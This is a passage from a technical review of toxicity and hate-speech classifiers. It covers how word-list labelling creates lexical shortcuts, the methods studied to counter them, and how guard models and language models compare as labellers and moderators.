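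Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the missed insults but also bring back false alarms. A classifier loses more by ignoring a word when that word is strong evidence of toxicity. Group names usually raise the odds of toxicity much less than insults do, which helps to explain why Kennedy and colleagues could reduce reliance on group names without losing recall, while Zhou and colleagues saw performance fall sharply when they reduced reliance on swear words.

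### Adding harmless examples

Instead of penalising a word, a developer can add harmless texts that contain it. Dixon and colleagues did this for the group names that were most over-represented in toxic Wikipedia comments. For each name, they added harmless texts until the share of toxic texts matched the share in the whole dataset. If T of the n comments containing a name are toxic, and the overall toxic share is π, the number to add is

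N = T / π − n.

By the researchers' published percentages, about 370 of the 640 training comments containing "gay" were toxic. Lowering that share to π, which is 9.6%, takes roughly 3,200 more harmless texts containing the word. The researchers also matched the toxic share at each text length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their neural network was sensitive to length.

They took the new texts from Wikipedia articles and assumed that all were harmless. A check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control model on the same number of randomly chosen article texts, to make sure that any improvement didn't come just from having more data.

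| Training data | AUC on real comments | AUC on template sentences | False-positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127,820 comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| Plus 4,620 random texts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| Plus 4,620 texts with group names | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The targeted texts reduced the unevenness in false-positive rates by 29% and hardly changed the AUC on real comments. The unevenness in the rates of missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7.

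Attanasio and colleagues object that adding texts in this way takes a lot of resources and requires a list of names, and that testing on the same names makes the result look better than it is. The addition took few resources here, since the new texts made up under 4% of the training data and needed almost no labelling. The other two objections do apply, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a hand-made list. Garg and colleagues add that testing on a fixed set of template sentences can't show whether the new texts introduced other biases.

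Insults would be harder to balance in this way, because encyclopedia articles often mention gay people but seldom contain friendly swearing. A developer who labels data with a word list would also have to exempt the added texts from the list, which would otherwise mark them all as toxic.

### Hard cases written by people

People can write the examples that existing data lack. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) began with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators then wrote hateful and harmless texts that they hoped it would misclassify. The researchers added these texts to the training data, trained a new classifier, and repeated the process for four rounds.

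From the second round on, annotators created half of the texts by editing others just enough to reverse the label. They might replace "black people" with "the local council" or add a "not". The two versions share most of their words, and those words can't predict which one is hateful. The final dataset has 41,255 texts, of which 54% are hateful.

| Round | Hateful texts misclassified | Harmless texts misclassified |
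|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The texts became harder as the annotators gained experience, so these rates understate the improvement. On held-out texts from the fourth round, macro F1 was 0.61 for the first classifier and 0.76 for the last. In the fourth round, the classifier still missed 44.5% of implicit hate, compared with 18.3% of threats.

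The last classifier got 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones right, while the first had an overall accuracy of 60%. The last classifier was far better than those available in 2020, though general-purpose language models now do slightly better, as Wang and Song's 2026 results show. After one round, the classifier caught 91% of the hateful cases but got only 67% of the harmless ones right, which was worse than before. The first round's texts were 65% hateful and included no edited pairs, so they may have taught the classifier to flag too much, which is why hard examples need to include enough harmless text.

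Vidgen and colleagues point out that HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test either, because the annotators' instructions in the second round targeted many of the same weaknesses. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation, they found 21 texts, about 0.05% of their data, that matched HateCheck cases. That rules out extensive direct copying, but the texts could still be similar in style. The method is also expensive. It took 20 annotators working flexible hours over four months, experts to settle disputed labels, and a system that could show the classifier's response as people wrote.

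### Labels from communities

A forum can supply the labels if its members gather there to express hostility to a group. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compared this approach with labelling with word lists. The researchers took Reddit forums hostile to Black people, fat people and women, and treated every comment in them as hateful. They used random Reddit comments as harmless examples.

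For comparison, they made lists of the 30 words most typical of each hostile forum. They labelled 50,000 random Reddit comments that contained a listed word as hateful and 50,000 that didn't as harmless. The table gives the accuracy of the same kind of simple classifier trained on each set of labels. For the word-list labels, it shows the result from the best of three lists. On the Reddit tests, where hostile and random comments were equally common, guessing would score 50%.

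| Target of the hostility | Training labels | Reddit | Voat, a similar site | Separate hate forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | Community | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Black people | Word list | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| Fat people | Community | 79% | 81% | not tested |
| Fat people | Word list | 57% | 60% | not tested |
| Women | Community | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Women | Word list | 70% | 69% | 79% |

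Community labels did clearly better than the word list everywhere except on the separate forum hostile to women, where the word list did slightly better, although Saleem and colleagues write that community labels did better in every case. Community labels also helped with hate that contained no slur, such as a sarcastic comment asking whether people were going to burn down their own town again.

The comparison favours community labels, because the test also counts every comment from a hostile forum as hateful. A classifier could do well by recognising the forum's usual subjects. When the researchers trained on one target group and tested on another, accuracy was only 51% to 60%. The strongest evidence that the classifier learned more than the subject comes from supportive forums, which discuss many of the same subjects in the same words. It told hostile comments from supportive ones with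 79% accuracy for the forums about Black people and 85% for those about weight.

Saleem and colleagues accept that hostile forums also contain ordinary chat, but argue that the amount of data makes up for the wrong labels. They read a sample of the classifier's errors on the racist forum and found that most of the posts it had classified as harmless really were harmless. The classifier had apparently learned a distinction more accurate than its labels. Chat in a hate forum varies a great deal, so the wrong labels aren't all tied to the same few words.

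### Filtering out easy examples

Some methods aim to weaken shortcuts by discarding training examples. Zhou and colleagues tested several that keep a third of the data. One discards tweets that very simple classifiers can label correctly, on the theory that these contain the shortcuts. Another keeps the "hard" tweets, whose labels a classifier gives a low probability throughout training.

Training on the hard third preserved accuracy, at 94.5%, and reduced the false-positive rate on group names from 10.2% to 6.3%. The rate for swear words fell only slightly, from 64.7% to 62.0%, and the rate for slurs stayed at 85.7%. Training on the "easy" third gave the lowest false-positive rate on swear words of any filter, 60.3%, even though swear words were more closely correlated with the toxic label in those tweets than in the full data (0.77 compared with 0.67). Weakening a correlation in the data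 therefore doesn't reliably weaken it in the classifier.

Filtering also risks discarding rare examples that the classifier needs. Only about 4% of the training tweets contained a group name and a similar share contained a slur, so the third of the data that remained had few of either.

Which examples to keep also depends on where the labels come from. Dong and colleagues kept the labels that their classifier rated most likely, whereas the hard third contains those rated least likely. If people labelled the data carefully, a hard example is often unusual but correctly labelled. If the labels come from a word list, "I felt like an idiot when I found the keys" will be hard for a classifier that has learned from context, because the list has mislabelled it. Keeping the hard third would then increase the proportion of wrong labels.

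### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues concluded that relabelling the data works better than training a less biased classifier on faulty labels. Their evidence for this concerns dialect, not listed words. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels this way. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

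| Method | False-positive rate on African American English | Gap in flag rates between Black and white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Training alongside a dialect detector | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hard third of the data | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The gap was measured on a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their own race. Relabelling did best on both measures, although it beat the hard third by only one point on false positives. F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.916. Zhou and colleagues argue that the test labels contain the same bias, so a classifier can lose points for a correct prediction.

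The method assumes that a tweet and its translation should have the same label. Garg and colleagues dispute this because some terms are acceptable from a Black speaker but not from others. Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably included little African American English. They also say the method doesn't extend to listed words because, for instance, swapping one group name for another can change a sentence's meaning, so the two versions may deserve different labels.

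Relabelling by reading each comment avoids that problem. Language models can now do this for whole datasets, as *"You" Is Not Toxic* did for Civil Comments, though their labels have biases too. Zhou and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that relabelling this way would help, but doesn't measure by how much.

### Combining many poor labels with a few good ones

A developer who can't afford to relabel everything can have people label a small part. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, tested this on Civil Comments with 46,232 human labels and 878,620 noisier labels from neural networks trained to imitate the human raters. The noisier labels were more biased against some groups than the human labels.

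Training BERT on only the human labels gave an AUC of about 0.943, as did training on the human and noisy labels mixed together. Training on both and then continuing on only the human labels gave 0.949, the best result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly better noisy labels, the advantage of this two-step training over mixing shrank from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points.

The final stage of training did little for fairness. In every version, a harmless comment that mentioned a group scored higher than one that didn't about 68% of the time. With an unbiased classifier, this would happen 50% of the time. The version trained only on human labels was best on this measure, but by less than one percentage point. Nanda and colleagues caution that other kinds of noise could give different results. Word lists produce one such kind, since their errors are far more common among comments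 that contain a listed word.

That pattern does make it easier to choose which comments people should read. In the running example, a random sample of 500 comments would contain about 20 harmless comments that the list had marked as toxic and 20 abusive ones that it had missed. If people instead read 250 comments with a listed word and 250 without, they would find about 100 of the harmless comments but only 11 of the missed abusive ones. The developer would need to weight the two halves to restore their true proportions, or the classifier would learn that listed words are far more common than they are.

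## Word lists and language models in moderation today

Moderation is moving from word lists and small classifiers to language models. Word lists still shape those models indirectly, because some developers use the lists to choose training text.

### Word lists as filters for training text

The best-known example is C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019 to train their T5 model. Their filter dropped every page that contained a word on Shutterstock's list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step to see what it had removed (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). The filter had cut the corpus from about 395 million documents to 365 million (8%), and from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those that stayed, as expected, since longer pages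 have more chances to match.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22% of the first sample and 36% of the second were neither sexual nor offensive. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The dialect figures are rougher, because they come from a model built on tweets, and it classed very few web pages as African American English.

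*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett and colleagues, 2024) argues that filters made for web pages work poorly on public-domain text, since much of it comes from scans of old books and newspapers, with misread characters. Arnett and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on labels from a language model, with separate scores for five kinds of harm.

Later web corpora have mostly avoided filtering page text with word lists. RefinedWeb (2023) blocked 4.6 million web domains and used a word list only to score web addresses, partly because of Dodge and colleagues' findings. Dolma (2024) used classifiers trained on human-labelled Wikipedia comments. This avoids deleting a medical page for one word, but the classifiers learn the faults of those labels, such as the link between "gay" and toxicity that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments.

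### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the Google service that many of the studies above used as a benchmark, is closing. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement. The closure removes a common research instrument as well as a moderation tool. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, citing Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), notes that hundreds of studies had relied on Perspective although nobody had validated it for research use.

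Guard models and general-purpose language models are taking its place. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Some guard models have fixed categories of harm, and others read the policy from their prompt. A general-purpose model can instead be given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, someone answering a question about the Perspective plugin recommended this second approach, saying that customers were using a language-model feature that could do everything the plugin did and be adapted to each community. Another user found that an older model, Gemini Flash 2.0, wasn't good enough for their community.

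### Five systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compares a word list with four trained systems on the same sentences. The word list is HurtLex without its most common words. The trained systems are a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages and three guard models from 2025: a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard.

Each system had to separate implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble hate, using examples from HateCheck and its multilingual versions. A system that relies mainly on vocabulary will tend to score the harmless sentences higher than the implicit hate. The AUC on this task therefore resembles Borkan and colleagues' BPSN AUC, although not every harmless sentence contains an offensive word.

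The table gives the English results. The word list produces no score, so its last figure is its balanced accuracy, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no decision.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
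| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The toxicity classifier did little better than guessing. PolyGuard ranked the sentences best but flagged even more harmless ones than the word list did, so its standard cut-off is too low for this task. At their standard settings, the large Qwen3Guard had a balanced accuracy of about 83% and PolyGuard 69%.

Individual native speakers who had labelled the English sentences reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99. That score is generous to them because HateCheck includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. In the other languages, the annotators scored between 0.70 and 0.96. The systems scored reliably below the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

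Larger models did not do better in every language. Across nine of the eleven languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The large Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi.

Hindi also shows why false alarms and misses need to be reported together, since someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The test sentences use the Latin alphabet, as much informal Hindi online does, but HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script. The list therefore matched nothing, so it had no false alarms and missed every hateful sentence. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more hate there.

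The study's three authors are the founder, a co-founder and a senior adviser of Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. They therefore have an interest in arguing that moderation should be based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, and the paper discloses this interest. They tested none of the company's products. Others can check the figures because the test sentences are public and the authors released their code.

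The guard models were also used outside their intended task. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, which may explain some of the false alarms. Because the hateful and harmless sentences are not matched pairs, a low AUC shows that a system separates the two sets poorly, but not which words caused the errors. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

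The results probably don't carry over to general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Wang and Song tested four such models, and all scored above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. That test covered more kinds of sentence, including easier ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a guard model isn't necessarily better for finding hate speech.

### Reclaimed slurs

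Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can express affection or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, with Perspective as a baseline, on roughly 300 posts containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, women and gay men. The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are old by now.

The researchers took the majority answer of the community annotators as the correct label and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

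κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across the three slurs together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the racial slur, nearly every system had a negative kappa, meaning it agreed with the community less often than expected by chance.

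The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. A word list with three entries would have given almost the same output. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer posts, but it nearly always labelled the ones it flagged as "hate", whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Labelling reclaimed uses this way conflicts with the model's own policy, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people.

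ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, takes its policy from the prompt, so the researchers could add a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the new sentence lowered the model's average violation score for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the gain could come from flagging fewer posts of both kinds. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64.

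The paper concludes that the prompt did not help ShieldGemma distinguish reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, but the average scores are not enough to establish this. Scores fell twice as far for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones. The two groups may have moved slightly apart, or the derogatory posts may have had scores so close to 1 that they barely changed. Comparing the AUC before and after the change would show whether the prompt helped.

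Among the general-purpose models, longer definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Whether F1 rose or fell, the models began to use vocabulary from the definitions in their explanations. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*.

Part of the disagreement with the community may come from differences in what the annotators and the systems were asked. The annotators were told to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets. The basic prompt gave the models no such information, and a moderator who doesn't know the author could reasonably be more suspicious of the same post. The moderation systems were built to make other judgements. WildGuard classifies whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and the researchers counted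 "harmful" as "derogatory". They made similar conversions for Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts and for ShieldGemma's and Perspective's scores. There were only about 100 posts for each slur, so modest differences between systems could be due to chance, but WildGuard's failure to distinguish the two uses is too consistent for the small sample to explain.

### Possible sources of the reliance on words

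These audits give good evidence that several current systems rely on particular words, but no evidence that lexicon labels caused this. Showing that would require training the same model on the same texts twice, once with labels from a list and once with labels from people. Comparing the systems above cannot show it, because they differ in size, design, training data and policy.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Human labels can link a slur to hate almost as strongly as a list does, especially if the texts were sampled by keyword or the annotators reacted to single words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that much of the multilingual guard models' training data is machine-translated English. Translations contain few of the ways speakers of a language quote, joke with or reclaim its insults.

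The written policy can also lead a model to flag a friendly use of a slur. ShieldGemma's policy, for example, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. A model that flags such a use may be applying the prohibition literally.

Filters like C4's could contribute earlier, when training text is selected. If a list has removed every page with a given slur, the remaining text will contain few examples of people discussing or reclaiming it. Word lists would then affect a model trained on that text even if no lexicon was used to label data for a classifier. Neither audit compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, so this remains a hypothesis.

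### Labels from language models

Language models can now label whole datasets, so a developer might use one instead of a word list. A model's labels depend on the whole comment, so it can recognise an insult that no list contains. *"You" Is Not Toxic* shows that language models can still make errors tied to a particular word, even an inoffensive one.

The study compares seven language models with crowd labels on news comments. The main corpus has 1.25 million comments, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. The researchers counted second-person words such as "you" and "your" in each comment that the raters had judged harmless. The table shows how often two Claude models flagged these comments and, for comparison, the rate for a single human rater, judged against the majority of the comment's other raters.

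| Second-person words in a harmless comment | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Four or more | 50.9% | 51.5% | 10.0% |

The Claude models flag 22% and 27% of comments, compared with about 7.6% for the crowd. A stricter cut-off reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even when each of the seven models flagged only as many comments as the crowd, a harmless comment with at least four second-person words was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as one with none.

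People who write "you" may also be ruder, so the researchers changed only the pronoun in each comment. In one sample of harmless replies deep in a discussion, changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. In similar replies without a "you", changing "they" to "you" raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

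However, the pronoun accounts for only a minority of Haiku's false alarms. Rewriting every second-person comment in a sample of 60,668 lowered the share of harmless comments Haiku flagged from 18.8% to 15.8%, and the share of toxic comments it caught from 65.0% to 60.7%.

Some of these false alarms look like correct decisions. No rater marked "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, but Haiku did, and many readers would agree. Most comments had only four raters, who saw each one without the comment it answered. Changing the pronoun in such a sentence also changes whom it insults, and people were never asked to judge the edited versions. The researchers respond to the objection that raters simply missed the rudeness by pointing to comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or objectionable in any other way. Among these, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% without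 a second-person word to 42.9% with four or more. A few missed insults are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Errors of this kind can produce false research findings. Replies tend to address someone, and deeper replies do so more often. In the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. In Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93 points. Random errors could not have done this. If a labeller catches a share TPR of toxic comments and flags a share FPR of harmless ones, whatever their depth, then

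measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend.

Haiku's rates of about 65% and 19% alone would shrink the true trend of −0.12 to about −0.06 without changing its direction. The measured trend reverses because the false alarms follow a word that becomes more common with depth.

A labeller's overall agreement with people doesn't reveal whether its errors create a false trend. The paper gives an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A labeller catches 80% of them and also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level, plus one percentage point more at each level below. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level.

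The false trend became steeper when the researchers told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and also when they showed it the comment being answered. The bias varies with the material. On forums from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than those without, when asked about the specific kind of abuse that each forum's labels covered. In conversations with chatbots, a second-person word made almost no difference.

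A classifier trained on Haiku's labels could learn that "you" is a sign of toxicity, although the study didn't train one. The link would be much weaker than the one a word list creates, because Haiku flagged about half of the harmless comments that had four or more second-person words, whereas a list flags every harmless comment that contains one of its entries. Labels from a language model are likely to be a better starting point than labels from a word list, but a developer should check them for words that predict the model's errors, including words that nobody would think to put on a list. The study didn't measure how the models treat harmless swearing or quoted slurs, which would be the closest comparison with a word list.

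Human labels are still useful in small numbers. The researchers used the model's scores to help choose which comments people should label, then used the human labels to correct the estimate of the trend. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. This method corrects a statistic about the whole corpus but doesn't fix the wrong labels on individual comments, so it doesn't by itself produce clean training data.

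### Precision on a real stream of tweets

Test suites contain a far higher proportion of hate than a platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) extended the HateDay collection to 540,000 tweets, all from one day in September 2022, and labelled them under Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time. In the random samples for eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The earlier HateDay paper reported 0.7%, and the new study's use of Twitter's policy is probably one reason for the difference.

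The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and the most downloaded open classifiers for each language. Perspective did best in all eight languages. The table gives its average precision next to the share of tweets that are hateful, which is the average precision random scores would achieve.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% |
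| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% |
| German | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 11% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% |

Each sample of 30,000 tweets contained between 32 and 181 hateful ones, so the exact values are uncertain. Even so, no cut-off in any language gave both high precision and high recall. On average across languages, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive but attacked no protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or spelling. These are familiar signs of reliance on wording, but the study doesn't trace them to how the training data was labelled.

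GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that is no longer current, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Its prompt excluded profanity and merely offensive posts from the definition of hate, but included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and listed age and serious disease among the protected characteristics. The annotators used a narrower definition based on direct attacks and incitement, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may have been correct under its instructions.

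The study also contains a small test of a word list. To check whether Twitter was removing the worst posts within minutes, Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets from that day for nine phrases that seemed to have no innocent use, such as "exterminate muslims" and "gas the jews". The search returned 90 tweets, and only five were genuine calls for violence. The list's precision was therefore under 6%, even though its phrases were much more specific than any single slur.

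Low precision rules out automatic removal, but a classifier can still help moderators decide what to read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator reading those top-scoring tweets would find one hateful tweet in about 22, compared with one in 345 at random. In the researchers' simulation, moderators read the tweets with the highest combination of hate score and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

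Such a review also produces useful training data. The highest-scoring tweets include many that swear, quote hate or use a slur harmlessly, and moderators label each one as they review it. Lexicon labelling always gets these tweets wrong. The training data would still need a random sample as well, because moderators would never see implicit abuse that the classifier scores low.
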